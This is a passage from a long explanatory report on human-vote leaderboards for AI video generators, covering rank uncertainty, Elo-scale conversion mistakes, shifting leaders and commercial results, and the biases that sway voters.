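| 3 | Google | 1371 | 1357–1385 | 1–8 |
| 4 | OpenAI | 1367 | 1358–1376 | 1–8 |
| 5 | Google | 1366 | 1355–1377 | 1–8 |
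| 6 | xAI | 1358 | 1349–1367 | 1–10 |
| 7 | Google | 1351 | 1340–1362 | 3–10 |

Arena finds a model's best possible place by counting the models whose whole interval lies above its own and adding one. No interval lay entirely above the xAI model's, so that model could have been first. Two lay entirely above the seventh model's, so its best possible place was third. Arena finds the worst possible place by counting the other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of the model's own and adding one. Five other models' intervals reached above 1365, the bottom of the leader's interval, so the leader could have been as low as sixth.

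The votes therefore couldn't put the first five models in a firm order, and the sixth could have been the best. Part of the uncertainty was about how to order different settings of a single model. CodeSOTA (2026) lists the Google entries in first, second, third and fifth place as versions of Veo 3.1 with sound.

Arena's rule is cautious because it ranks each model as if its true score were at the top of its interval and every other model's were at the bottom, a combination that rarely occurs by chance. The March leader was 23 points ahead of the xAI model. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin of error on that gap is √(16² + 9²), or about 18 points, so a test of just those two models would have found a difference. Across a whole leaderboard, however, the rule may not be cautious enough. With 37 models and 95% intervals, about two intervals should miss the true score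 by chance. Chiang and colleagues note that a ranking strictly needs intervals wide enough to contain all the true scores at once.

Artificial Analysis now simulates the full leaderboard to find the range of ranks for each model, and its intervals include the uncertainty in every other model's rating.

By May, Arena's top two models each had only one possible place, because Seedance's interval ran from 1448 to 1466 and HappyHorse's from 1426 to 1444. Seedance led by 22 points. In March, a gap of 23 points had not been enough to separate first from sixth, because the margins of error were larger. Even with the order settled, a 22-point lead meant that Seedance would get only 53 of every 100 votes against HappyHorse. A rank range shows how certain the order is, so readers need the gap in points to judge the size of the preference.

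The order became uncertain again as new models arrived. In an Arena table from after June 2026, the top five scores ran from 1515±15 to 1491±19, and any of the five could have been first. The leader had 1,777 votes, while the second-place model had 21,934. When several models are about equally good, the one at the top has often had some luck, and its score is more likely to fall than rise as votes come in. This applies especially to new models, whose scores are based on few votes.

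### When votes repeat one another

All these margins are too small if the software treats votes as independent when they partly repeat one another. Artificial Analysis treats every vote as independent and concedes that its intervals may be slightly narrow if votes from the same evaluator or on the same prompt are correlated.

Votes are very probably correlated. An evaluator who loves saturated colours will consistently favour the same models, so 50 votes from that person carry less information than one vote each from 50 people. Prompts have a similar effect. If a model's stored clip of the five skiers shows one of them with a third ski, most people who see it will vote against it. Those votes show that the clip is bad, but they are all about a single run of the generator.

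The standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of votes in each group and ρ is the correlation between two votes in the same group. Suppose a model has 8,000 votes, 8 on each of 1,000 prompts, with a correlation of 0.1. The variance is then 1.7 times as large, so a margin of ±9 points should be about ±12. If all eight votes on each prompt agreed, the margin should be about ±25. Artificial Analysis hasn't published the correlations, so outsiders can't check whether "slightly" is accurate. The company could check by having its bootstrap resample whole prompts and whole evaluators instead of single votes.

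Prompts are less of a problem for Arena because visitors keep writing new ones, but a visitor who returns every day still votes according to the same taste.

### Can one number describe a generator?

Collecting more votes doesn't help if the Bradley–Terry model's central assumption is wrong. The model gives each generator a single strength, which implies that if voters prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C. Video generators could easily break this rule. Suppose the prompts are split equally among portraits, shop signs and action scenes. From best to worst, voters rank the generators A, B, C on portraits, B, C, A on shop signs, and C, A, B on action scenes. They will then prefer A to B on portraits and action scenes, which is two thirds of the time. They will also prefer B to C two thirds of the time, and C to A two thirds of the time.

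The Bradley–Terry fit gives all three models the same score and predicts a 50% share in every matchup. The choice between them still matters a great deal for any particular job, which a user might not realize from a three-way tie. The ranking here also depends on how often each pair meets. If A met B far more often than it met C, an unweighted fit would put A above B. Chiang and colleagues correct for this by weighting each vote in inverse proportion to the chance of showing that pair, so that every pairing counts equally.

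One chatbot's lead over another can vary this widely by topic. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with another version of GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 won 53% of the comparisons on film recommendations and 97% on programming games in Python, which are leads of 23 and 585 points on the Elo scale. Thirty prompts give only a rough estimate, and the judge may have favoured another version of itself, but neither is likely to explain a difference of that size. A single overall score would have averaged the two results, just as a video generator's overall score can hide the fact that it renders faces well and lettering poorly.

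### A gap of 405 points that wasn't

*T2AV-Compass* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for video with sound, seems at first to disprove the single-strength assumption. Five trained annotators compared clips from five systems on 50 prompts. In each comparison, they had to choose a winner for following the instructions and a winner for realism. Google's Veo 3.1 came first with 2,607 points and Alibaba's Wan 2.6 second with 2,203. On the usual scale, that gap predicts that Veo will win 91% of their direct comparisons, but it won 76.5%.

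The mistake is in the scale. Cao and colleagues write each strength as a natural logarithm, θ = ln(s), and multiply it by 400 to get points. That factor is right for base-10 logarithms, but for natural logarithms it should be 400/ln(10), or about 174, as Ascent Stats' *Converting Bradley-Terry model parameters to Elo ratings* shows. All the gaps in *T2AV-Compass* are therefore 2.3 times too large. The fitted strengths were 2.768 for Veo and 1.757 for Wan. The difference of 1.011 equals 176 ordinary points and predicts that Veo wins 73% of the time, close to the annotators' 76.5%. Cao and colleagues also state that a 400-point gap implies a 90.9% chance of winning, but on their scale it implies 73%.

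With the right conversion, the single-strength model fits these results well, predicting the win rates for all ten pairs to within 4.3 percentage points. A good fit wasn't guaranteed, because the model had only four adjustable gaps with which to reproduce ten win rates. The preferences also contain no circles, since each system beat every system ranked below it. But the test was fairly easy because the systems were so unequal. The weakest won less than 6% of its comparisons with each of the others, and circles are much more likely among systems of similar quality, such as the leaders on Arena. Pooling all the prompts could also hide large differences between topics.

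The same mistake is easy to make elsewhere. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe Arena's conversion as multiplying the strengths by 400 and adding 1,000, which is correct only if the strengths are base-10 logarithms, as they were in the early Arena code. Readers can check any leaderboard that publishes head-to-head results by comparing those results with the percentages that the point gaps predict.

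### Why scores from two leaderboards cannot be subtracted

The difference between scores from two leaderboards has no meaning, because each leaderboard chooses its own constant c. In June 2026, Kling v3 led a smaller text-to-video leaderboard with 2,031 points, according to LLM Stats' *Best AI for Video Generation in 2026* (2026), while HappyHorse-1.0 had 1,211 points on Artificial Analysis. Subtracting these scores would imply that Kling leads by 820 points and would win more than 99% of the votes against HappyHorse. On Artificial Analysis, however, Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro) was 118 points behind HappyHorse, a gap that corresponds to about a third of the votes for Kling.

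Aligning the two scales on a shared model would remove the difference in constants, but the gaps between models could still differ in size. Careless voting, for instance, shrinks the gaps. If a fifth of the voters clicked at random, a true preference of 66% would appear as 62%, and a 112-point lead would shrink to 88. Harder prompts can widen the gaps.

Separate rankings on the same site have the same problem. In June, HappyHorse had 1,357 points on Artificial Analysis for silent clips and 1,211 for clips with sound. The 146-point difference doesn't measure how much its sound put people off, because no voter compared a silent clip with one that had sound. Only gaps within a ranking are meaningful. HappyHorse led Seedance 2.0 by 84 points in the silent ranking, but the two were level in the ranking with sound. Sound may well explain the change, although the two rankings could also have used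 different prompts.

Comparing scores across two versions of one benchmark is no safer, because several things can change at once, as they did between the two LTX-2.3 rankings. Scores from different dates are easier to compare if the rules have stayed the same. On Arena, OpenAI's highest-ranked model had 1367 points on 6 March and 1368 on 12 May, while the total number of votes grew by 70%. It was fourth both times, but its gap to first place grew from 14 points to 89.

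## Who has led, and does the top rank decide the competition?

Eight companies led or shared the lead in at least one video ranking on Arena or Artificial Analysis between February 2025 and November 2026. Few stayed there for more than about three months, and most were barely ahead of the next company. Commercial success has not matched the rankings. OpenAI closed its Sora app within about two months of ranking fourth on Arena, 14 points behind the leader. Investors valued Kling at about $18 billion while its ranked models were in the lower half of an Artificial Analysis leaderboard.

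### The succession of leaders

The Japanese computer-graphics magazine CGWORLD (2025) reported that Google's Veo 2 passed Kling 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's first Sora model on Artificial Analysis in February 2025. Runway announced in December that its Gen-4.5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis. On Arena, Veo 3.1 was just ahead of Sora 2 Pro that month, according to SiliconFlow's *Text to Video Models* (2025).

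Early in 2026, xAI's Grok Imagine led both text-to-video and image-to-video on Artificial Analysis and cost much less than its competitors, as *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* reports. Aigazine, relying on a post on X, reported that it also ranked first on Arena for image-to-video. The most recent newcomer, Sand.ai's MAGI-2, topped image-to-video on Artificial Analysis in late November, according to 量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026).

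The table lists the leaders, with scores where they are known. Artificial Analysis ranks clips with and without sound separately, while Arena mixes them.

| Date | Leaderboard | Task and sound | Leader | Best rival from another company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | Artificial Analysis | Text-to-video, silent | Google, Veo 2 | Kuaishou, Kling 1.5 Pro |
| Dec 2025 | Artificial Analysis | Text-to-video, silent | Runway, Gen-4.5 | – |
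| 12 Dec 2025 | Arena | Text-to-video | Google, Veo 3.1 (1,383) | OpenAI, Sora 2 Pro (1,356) |
| 27 Jan 2026 | Arena | Text-to-video | Google, Veo 3.1, and OpenAI, Sora 2 Pro (1,370 each) | xAI, Grok Imagine Video (1,357) |
| Early 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Both tasks, sound unclear | xAI, Grok Imagine 1.0 | – |
| 6 Mar 2026 | Arena | Text-to-video | Google, Veo 3.1 (1,381) | OpenAI, Sora 2 Pro (1,367) |
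| About Mar 2026 | Arena | Image-to-video | xAI, Grok Imagine Video (1,406) | Google, Veo 3.1 |
| 6 Apr 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Text-to-video, probably silent | ByteDance, Seedance 2.0 (1,274) | Skywork AI, SkyReels V4 (1,245) |
| 12 May 2026 | Arena | Text-to-video | ByteDance, Seedance 2.0 (1,457) | Alibaba, HappyHorse-1.0 (1,435) |
| June 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Text-to-video, silent | Alibaba, HappyHorse-1.0 (1,357) | ByteDance, Seedance 2.0 (1,273) |
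| June 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Text-to-video, with sound | ByteDance, Seedance 2.0, and Alibaba, HappyHorse-1.0 (1,211 each) | Kuaishou, Kling 3.0 Omni (1,099) |
| 24 Aug 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Image-to-video, silent | Google, Gemini Omni Flash (1,365) | MiniMax, H3 (1,346) |
| 24 Aug 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Image-to-video, with sound | ByteDance, Seedance 2.0 (1,191) | MiniMax, H3 (1,184) |
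| Early Sept 2026 | Arena | Text-to-video | Google, probably Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash (1,515) | Alibaba, Wan 3.0, and a Black Forest Labs model (1,494 each) |
| Oct 2026 | Artificial Analysis, v1.1 | Image-to-video, with sound | MiniMax, H3 (1,140) | Black Forest Labs, FLUX 3 Max, and ByteDance, Seedance 2.5 (1,138 each) |
| 5 Nov 2026 | Arena | Both tasks | Google, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | – |
| 26 Nov 2026 | Artificial Analysis, v2.1 | Image-to-video, sound unclear | Sand.ai, MAGI-2 | – |

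The names in the September row are inferred from the dates Arena added each model. Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash joined the text-to-video ranking on 27 August and Wan 3.0 on 4 September, which fits the low vote counts of the top Google and Alibaba entries.

Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash is the latest model to lead Arena, having reached first place on 5 November, according to DoNews. IT之家 reported that in the week of 9 to 15 November, Seedance 2.0 was sixth, Seedance 2.5 seventh and Wan 3.0 eighth. Wan 3.0 had entered the ranking in the top three ten weeks earlier. Seedance 2.5 ranked below the version it was meant to succeed, so a new release doesn't always move a company up.

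### How long does a lead last?

A company can lead for longer than any one of its models. Google was first or tied for first in text-to-video on Arena in December, January and March. ByteDance led by May, and Google was first again by September. Google has since replaced its own leading model at least once. On Artificial Analysis, first place for image-to-video passed from ByteDance to MiniMax to Sand.ai between 24 August and 26 November. Better models may not account for all of that turnover, because the benchmark changed from version 1.1 to 2.1 during the period and Sand.ai's lead may have been for silent clips. In the silent ranking, Gemini Omni Flash was first in both August and October.

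The leads are narrow. In the table rows that give both scores, the leader was less than 30 points ahead of the best model from another company, except for HappyHorse's 84-point lead in June and the two shared first places. With a 29-point lead, a model would be expected to win about 54 of every 100 votes against the other model.

The top models have improved quickly, even though leads have been small. Sora 2 Pro, OpenAI's highest-ranked model, is a convenient baseline because its Arena score barely changed, from 1,367 points in March to 1,368 in May and 1,367 in early September. Over that period it fell from fourth place to eleventh as stronger models were released. The leader would have won about 52% of direct votes against it in March, 63% in May and 70% in September.

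Of the nine highest-ranked models on Arena in September, only Seedance 2.0 had been in the ranking on 12 May. Its score had risen by 22 points, but it had dropped from first to seventh. In May, only ByteDance and Alibaba had a model within 60 points of first place. By September, seven companies did, including Meta and Black Forest Labs, the German developer of FLUX.

Progress within one company can be as fast. Sand.ai released a preview of MAGI-2 in August and the full model in November. 量子位 reports that the full model averages 152 points more than the preview across four tasks on Artificial Analysis. If the gap were the same in each task, voters would prefer the full model about 71% of the time. The full model is also more than four times as large as the preview.

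This pace wasn't obvious a year earlier. In October 2025, *There is no God Tier video model*, an investor's essay (Moore, 2025), argued that visible progress in the models had slowed and that competition was shifting to products built on them. For about five months, the Arena scores were consistent with a slowdown. The leader had 1,383 points on 12 December and 1,381 on 6 March, a difference well within the margins of error. By September, however, the top score had risen by 134 points, so the winter of 2025–26 looks like a pause between generations of models.

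### An unknown model takes first place

Magic Hour's *Text to Video Model Leaderboard* (2026) shows Seedance 2.0 leading text-to-video on Artificial Analysis on 6 April 2026, 29 points ahead of SkyReels V4. HappyHorse-1.0 was not in the top three. It took first place later that month with no developer named, and Alibaba then confirmed that it had made the model.

Reka's *Where models stand* lists HappyHorse with 1,368 points and Seedance, the previous leader, with 1,271. Seedance's score had barely changed, so HappyHorse's lead didn't come from a drop in Seedance's rating. The 97-point gap is large for the top of a video ranking and means voters would prefer HappyHorse in about 64% of matchups.

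Blind voting made this possible. In an ordinary product review, people might have distrusted an anonymous model, or favored one they knew came from Alibaba. Here, voters compared HappyHorse's clips with those of much better-known models without knowing which model had made which clip. Blind voting also lets a small company show that it has caught up with Google or ByteDance without first building a reputation.

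The anonymity was probably incomplete, since Artificial Analysis had to get the clips from someone and may have known who made them when the public did not. A developer that enters anonymously can also wait for the result before claiming its model, and may choose not to claim one that does badly.

HappyHorse's win was also limited. It had a large lead for silent clips but not for clips with sound. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that HappyHorse trailed Seedance in both tasks on Arena, by ten points in image-to-video. By early September it ranked tenth on Arena for text-to-video, with almost the same score as in May.

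### Why did OpenAI close Sora?

Sora shows that a high rank isn't enough to keep a product on the market. OpenAI released the Sora app with its Sora 2 models at the end of September 2025, and Arena added the models to its text-to-video ranking on 14 October. In January 2026, Sora 2 Pro was level with Google's leading model. According to Activant Capital's *Is Video AI Having Its GPT-3 Moment?* (2026), OpenAI ended the consumer app seven months after launch, which would be around April.

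Activant, an investment firm, cites reports that the Sora app was using $15 million of computing a day and had earned $1.4 million in total from in-app purchases. If both figures are right, that revenue would have covered little more than two hours of the app's computing costs. Sora was also taking up processors that OpenAI needed for other work.

The in-app purchase figure excludes what other companies paid to use the models, so Sora's total income was higher, but a somewhat better rank could hardly have closed a gap of that size. *三条路线、一个赛点，谁能在AI视频的万亿牌局中笑到最后？* (王, 2026) also attributes the closure to commercial difficulties. Both explanations come from outside OpenAI.

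Sora 2 Pro fell further behind the top of Arena that spring, which may have played some part. To catch up, OpenAI would have needed to spend more on a new model while the existing one was already losing money. The trouble wouldn't have shown in the ranking, because Arena collected about 17,000 more votes on Sora 2 Pro between May and September and voters preferred its clips about as often as before.

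### What sells a video generator?

Kling, by contrast, raised a large sum despite ranking low. In October, the two versions of Kling 3.0 in Artificial Analysis's ranking of image-to-video with sound were 17th and 18th out of 23 models. In early November, Kuaishou completed a 19.8 billion yuan sale of new shares in its Kling business, which valued the business at about $18 billion. DoNews calls it the largest single funding round for any video-model company. Tencent, Alibaba's cloud division and Baidu are among the shareholders, although all three groups develop their own video models.

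Kling 4.0 was not yet in that ranking, so investors may have been judging a better model than the ones voters had seen. A valuation also reflects expected future earnings, so it doesn't show what Kling makes today. But investors also backed other companies that weren't in first place. Shengshu, whose Vidu Q3 Pro was 16th in the same ranking, raised $500 million. Sand.ai announced a $200 million round three weeks before its MAGI-2 reached the top.

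Customers also have to be able to get the model. In June, Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse shared first place for text-to-video with sound, but Artificial Analysis listed no API for Seedance 2.0 and marked HappyHorse's as "coming soon". Companies use APIs to build a model into their own products, and the highest-ranked model available through its maker's API was Kling 3.0 Omni, in third place. Veo 2 was similarly limited at first in 2025, when it was available through two partner services but not yet to the public on Google's own cloud platform.

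ByteDance and Google can reach people who never look at a leaderboard. ByteDance put Seedance 2.0 into CapCut, its video-editing app. Oberoi reports that Google offers Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash to subscribers of its most expensive AI plan through the Gemini app, and lets others try some of its features free in Flow and Google Vids. This reach doesn't show how much either company earns from video. OpenAI also had a famous brand and a large audience, but users who make free or cheap clips add to the computing bill.

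Price matters even to the leader. Google cut its price by 30% when it released Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, which went straight to the top of Arena. Google would have had less reason to do so if it had expected first place alone to bring in customers. Moore's view that products would decide the competition has therefore held up better than the idea that the models had stopped improving much.

A top rank probably helps an unknown company most. Few people outside the industry had reason to try a Sand.ai model before November, whereas people would have used Google's next model at any rank near the top. For a large company, losing first place by ten points changes little about who can use its model, what it costs or which apps include it.

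### First at what?

Companies and the technology press still treat ranks as major news, often without the details readers need to judge them. In October, 机器之心's *一家影视公司为什么能做出全球第二的视频模型？* (2026) described Utopai X, made by a film company, as the world's second-best video model. Utopai X had appeared on Artificial Analysis's text-to-video leaderboard in late September with 1,150 points.

The article's opening sentence gives the task and the score, and describes Utopai X as second in the world and first in the United States. It omits whether the clips had sound and whether the leader was two points ahead or 100. Being first in the United States adds no information about quality, since a second-place American model is always the top American model if the leader is from another country.

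量子位's headline about MAGI-2 is even vaguer. It says a Chinese open-source newcomer has taken first place in the world, but doesn't name the task. The article says the ranking was for image-to-video, but its text doesn't give the sound setting or the size of the lead. The model also wasn't open when the article appeared, as Sand.ai had only announced that it planned to release the weights soon.

Headlines about rankings can also be ambiguous. The headline of IT之家's digest for the second week of November placed Chinese models in the top five of Arena's video ranking, but the digest's text placed the best of them sixth. The headline may have referred to companies instead of models, or to another of Arena's video rankings.

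The October image-to-video standings on Artificial Analysis show how much such wording can leave out. MiniMax H3 ranked first for clips with sound, with 1,140 points, and Seedance 2.0 ranked seventh with 1,121. H3 would have won about 53 of every 100 votes against Seedance, and its rank could have been anywhere from first to sixth. In the ranking for clips without sound, Google's Gemini Omni Flash was first, 12 points ahead of H3. MiniMax and Google could both have claimed the world's top image-to-video model on the same day, each citing a different ranking.

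## What sways voters besides the quality of the clip?

MiniMax H3's October lead over Seedance 2.0 amounted to winning about 53 votes in 100. When the margin is that small, anything that shifts three votes in 100 towards one model can decide the order. Voters' habit of picking the left-hand clip does little harm, because the software can shuffle the sides and spread the effect over all models. Louder sound or a recognisable style is a more serious problem because it can help the same model across many matchups, and collecting more votes won't remove this bias.

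### Position on the screen

Some people favour one side of the screen. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation*, tested each of their video annotators for this preference and excluded those who showed it. How common it is remains less clear, since the measurements come from text. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people comparing two written responses in random order chose the second almost exactly half the time. Raters in *PlaylistEval* (2026), who compared written answers about long videos, favoured neither position.

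Arena found the left-hand bias in an experiment that, from March 2026, turned one in ten ordinary chats into a battle between two random models. It corrected for the bias in its text, vision, search and document rankings. It did not list video, probably because its video section had no ordinary chats to convert.

Artificial Analysis shuffles the sides, so the habit works like random clicking and narrows the gaps between models without changing their order.

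### Colour, sharpness and movement

Voters can see at a glance that a clip is sharp, colourful and dramatically lit, but they may need a second viewing to notice that a ski pole has passed through the skier's arm. *VEFX-Bench* (2026), a video-editing benchmark, partly supports this. Two annotators gave the same score for rendering quality 87% of the time, but only 72% of the time for unrequested changes to the rest of the clip. Comparing clips side by side may make their look count for more, because a plain clip looks plainer next to a vivid one.

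Looks may not decide the vote. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models*, compared five early generators, three of them open. The open models differed little in picture and motion quality, and people preferred Latte, which followed the prompt better. Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits (2026), in *WORLDJEN*, tested six generators with human votes and an AI judge. The judge's scores for colour harmony ranged only from 4.59 to 4.86 out of 5, while those for physical mechanics ranged from 2.73 to 3.45. If people see the clips as the judge did, colour can't explain much of the gap between these models, because they all handle colour well. But the judge may have missed differences in colour that people notice.

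Movement can help or hurt a model. A sweeping action shot impresses people, but it also gives the model more chances to get limbs and objects wrong, while a nearly still clip hides such faults. Researchers often specify that they want movement. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, told professional annotators to look for clear movement and to mark down still scenes. Artificial Analysis writes prompts that call for large movements, so a clip with little movement also fails to follow the prompt. On Arena, a visitor who types "a woman on a mountain" hasn't specified how much movement to show, so the vote depends more on taste.

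Artificial Analysis limits some purely technical differences between clips. It encodes every clip in the same format, never enlarges a low-resolution one, and caps the peak data rate at 10 megabits per second so that a model can't gain much from lighter compression. These rules don't change a clip's contrast, colour or artificial lens blur.

### Loudness

Audio engineers match the volume of two recordings before comparing them, because listeners tend to judge the louder one as better. Loudness probably affects votes on video with sound in the same way. Artificial Analysis adjusts each clip towards −18 LUFS (a standard unit of perceived loudness). It changes the volume by one fixed amount throughout the clip, so the balance between speech and music stays the same.

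The adjustment equalises only the overall loudness. A clip with a quiet conversation and one loud crash can have the same overall loudness as a clip with steady music, but the crash may still startle a voter wearing headphones.

Sound may have a disproportionate influence on votes. In *StudioBench* (2026), nine trained raters judging films made by AI systems agreed well on sound but much less on picture, facial expression and lip sync. If leaderboard voters are similar, a bad soundtrack will lose a model more votes than equally bad acting, because more people will notice it.

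### Do voters watch to the end?

Minimum viewing times can't stop a voter from forming an opinion in two seconds and then waiting for the voting button to unlock. This applies to the 8-second minimum on Artificial Analysis, the 10-second timer that Inbasekar and colleagues used, and the stricter rule in *ManimCode* (2026), a test of educational animations. That rule required both videos to play for at least 90% of their length, and dragging the slider to the end didn't count.

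How much quick voting harms a ranking depends on when the faults appear. Inbasekar and colleagues argue that unnatural motion is most visible at the start of an action. If so, voters who decide quickly miss little. But other faults show up later, such as a face that slowly changes or a handbag that vanishes while the camera is elsewhere. A leaderboard's operators could measure the problem by showing new voters only the first three seconds of pairs that earlier voters have judged. If the new voters chose the same winners, the rest of the clip would hardly be affecting the ranking.

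Annotators may also tire during long sessions and start guessing. Three of Inbasekar's seven annotators judged all 750 pairs, which took each at least two hours of viewing, with a reminder to rest after every 50 pairs. One of the three, a co-author, later judged all 750 again and made the same choice 89.7% of the time. If each of that person's choices was either firm or random, about a fifth were random, so tiredness hadn't reduced the work to guessing. But this is only one motivated annotator, who may have remembered some clips.

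Tired voters mostly add noise, but they could also judge by whatever is easiest to see, which would favour the model with more striking clips. Zhang and colleagues limited each crowd worker to 250 comparisons. Artificial Analysis's quality checks should catch text-to-video evaluators who stop paying attention. Arena allowed only two generations a day, so its voters had little chance to tire.

### Can voters tell who made the clip?

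A logo in the corner shows who made a clip, and a familiar synthetic voice or a typical face may do the same. Length can also be a clue. In Inbasekar's study, Google's Veo 3.1 Fast made clips of about eight seconds, while the other five models made clips of about five. The annotators saw only "Video A" and "Video B", and Inbasekar and colleagues consider it infeasible that anyone favoured a particular model. But four of the seven annotators were experts, and any of them could have worked out which clips came from Veo, so the blinding was weaker than it looked. Veo finished first, though it may have deserved to, since the AI judge also put it first.

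Arena reveals the models' names after every vote, so someone who votes regularly for a few weeks could learn what each company's clips tend to look like. Artificial Analysis's playback rules for text-to-video cover resolution, encoding, length and loudness, but not logos.

In the chatbot conversations that Arena turned into battles, voters favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena now corrects for this too. Users may have recognised a familiar style or liked the consistency. A model may also continue a conversation better when a closely related model started it.

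A small share of voters who recognise a model could change a video ranking. Suppose two models are equally good, and a tenth of voters recognise one of them and always vote for it. That model gets 55% of the votes and a lead of 35 points, which is more than most leads at the top. Voters who dislike the company would offset part of this lead. A leaderboard's operators could measure how often voters recognise a model by asking them to guess the maker before the names are revealed, then comparing their accuracy with chance.

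### How often do two people agree?

Researchers usually report agreement between raters as Krippendorff's α, which is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Raters who always agree score 1, and raters who choose at random score about 0. When two options are equally popular, random choices agree 50% of the time, so raters who agree 65% of the time score 0.3.

Agreement on video preferences is usually near that level. Inbasekar and colleagues' annotators agreed on 66.9% of choices, with an α of 0.273. One annotator repeated 89.7% of their earlier choices, so the disagreement probably came mostly from differences between people and less from carelessness.

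*TasteRoute* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows where people agree. Nine annotators used shared rules to mark 3,128 clips from 30 versions of video generators as acceptable, borderline or unacceptable, then ranked the clips by personal taste.

| Pair of clips | How often two annotators preferred the same clip |
|---|---|
| At least one annotator had rejected a clip | 83–85% |
| Both clips acceptable, but one with a defect | 64–66% |
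| Both clips clean, image-to-video | 62% |
| Both clips clean, text-to-video | 57% |

Tam and colleagues call the last figures barely better than a coin flip, but votes on a single pair can still be quite lopsided. If a share p of people prefer the more popular clip, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². At 57% agreement, p ≈ 0.69, so the more popular clip in a typical clean pair would get about 69% of the votes. Two models can still tie overall if each makes the more popular clip on half the prompts.

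As generators improve, more pairs of clips will be free of obvious flaws, and the ranking will depend more on voters' taste. Tam and colleagues found that the group's favourite for a request was also an individual's favourite only 34–55% of the time, compared with 19–28% for a random pick. In 7% of requests, the majority preferences formed a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Some of this disagreement may be chance. Tam and colleagues trained software on each annotator's past choices to predict which model that person would prefer. On pairs where two annotators had made opposite choices, it was right 55.2% of the time, compared with 50% for predictions that didn't depend on the annotator. The software had no access to the clips, so its predictions couldn't reflect someone's dislike of a particular face.

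### Enthusiasts, paid evaluators and film professionals

It is hard to tell whether film professionals vote differently from Arena's visitors, because studies of different groups also tend to use different questions. In *AniMatrix* (2026), six professional anime designers marked clips as correct, erroneous or hallucinated. *MotionInsight* (2026) had 21 students and researchers score faults in movement. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) asked annotators mainly whether a clip showed the right outcome, and sent disputed clips to more annotators. Participants in *SynthForensics* (2026) compared clips for realism; 80% of them were aged 18 to 35, and almost half called themselves experts in AI or computer vision. In *CodingVBench* (2026), people chose between videos drawn by code and videos generated by MiniMax H3.

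| Study | Raters | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SynthForensics* | Mostly young, many with AI expertise | Which clip is more realistic | α 0.15–0.26 |
| Inbasekar and colleagues | Four experts, three others | Which clip they prefer | α 0.27 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Crowd workers | Which clip they prefer | α 0.30 |
| *CodingVBench* | Annotators | Coded or generated video | κ 0.54–0.59 |
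| *MotionInsight* | Students and researchers | Faults in movement | α 0.68–0.80 |
| *AniMatrix* | Professional anime designers | Errors | κ 0.71–0.83 |
| *WorldReasonBench* | Annotators, with disputed clips rated again | Mainly correctness | α 0.74 |

Two of the studies use Fleiss' κ, which also runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement but isn't interchangeable with α. The anime designers agreed with each other far more than Inbasekar's mixed group did, but so did the students and researchers in *MotionInsight*, who, like the designers, were looking for faults. Agreement therefore seems to depend more on what raters are asked than on their profession.

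Tam and colleagues had five professional video creators and four general annotators judge the same clips, which a fair comparison of the two groups requires. Each of the nine agreed with the others on 63–79% of comparisons. That range doesn't show whether the professionals agreed more with each other than with the annotators.

Payment may also affect votes. Zhang and colleagues note that crowd workers follow instructions carefully because they want to get paid. Because of Artificial Analysis's quality checks, evaluators who want to keep the work have a reason to choose what most people would choose. Arena's visitors have no such reason, but they come because they enjoy trying AI models, and they may reward novelty more than a film editor would.

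People also differ in how strongly they express a preference. In Inbasekar's study, the annotator from visual art called the winner "much better" in 62.6% of comparisons, and the mathematician in only 5.2%. Inbasekar and colleagues ignored these labels when they calculated the ranking. Artificial Analysis avoids the problem by asking only which clip is better.

### Who chooses the prompts?

The choice of prompts can change which model wins, even if the voters stay the same. In Tam and colleagues' text-to-video tests, Veo 3.1 Lite was the best model overall but didn't win for 5 of the 12 kinds of prompt. Seedance 2.0 Mini was better at close-ups of faces, Kling 2.5 Pro at animals, and Grok Imagine at product and interface shots, quoted text and camera movement. In image-to-video, the overall winner didn't win for 8 of the 12.

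A model's overall rank depends partly on what visitors choose to make. Arena analysed more than 4 million prompts for still images and found that about 43% were for photorealistic or cinematic pictures and only about 10% were for 3D work. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2512 ranked 13th overall but sixth for portraits. The mix for video could differ, but if it were similar, an overall ranking would depend much more on how well a model makes cinematic shots than on how well it makes clean diagrams.

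Arena found that visitors also ask its image models for things no image model can make, such as résumés and videos. After it filtered out about 15% of prompts, strong models gained points and weak ones lost them. Votes on impossible requests are close to random, so they had been narrowing the gaps between the models' scores.

The people who choose the test prompts introduce their own preferences. Inbasekar and colleagues started with about 1.7 million prompts written by people, kept about 5,000 after a first filter and eventually tested 50. They chose prompts that each suited at least five kinds of test, and an AI model rewrote them to be more demanding. Such prompts expose weaknesses well, but someone who wants a short clip of a cat may never write anything like them.

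### Hints that help and hints that steer

A hint can correct simple inattention. If the prompt asks for a conversation, the hint can remind voters to watch the speakers' lips, and fewer people will choose a clip just for its warm lighting. Training has a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues asked two groups of people recruited by a laboratory to compare clips. One group received only a definition of each question, while the other received detailed guidance and examples. Agreement was higher within the trained group, with an α of 0.321 against 0.164 for motion quality and 0.284 against 0.195 for overall preference.

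The training also affected the ranking. The trained group ranked the models in the same order as a group of crowd workers, while the untrained group did not. Zhang and colleagues take this agreement as a sign of good annotation, but the crowd workers had received the same kind of training, so the two groups may have agreed because they had learned the same rules.

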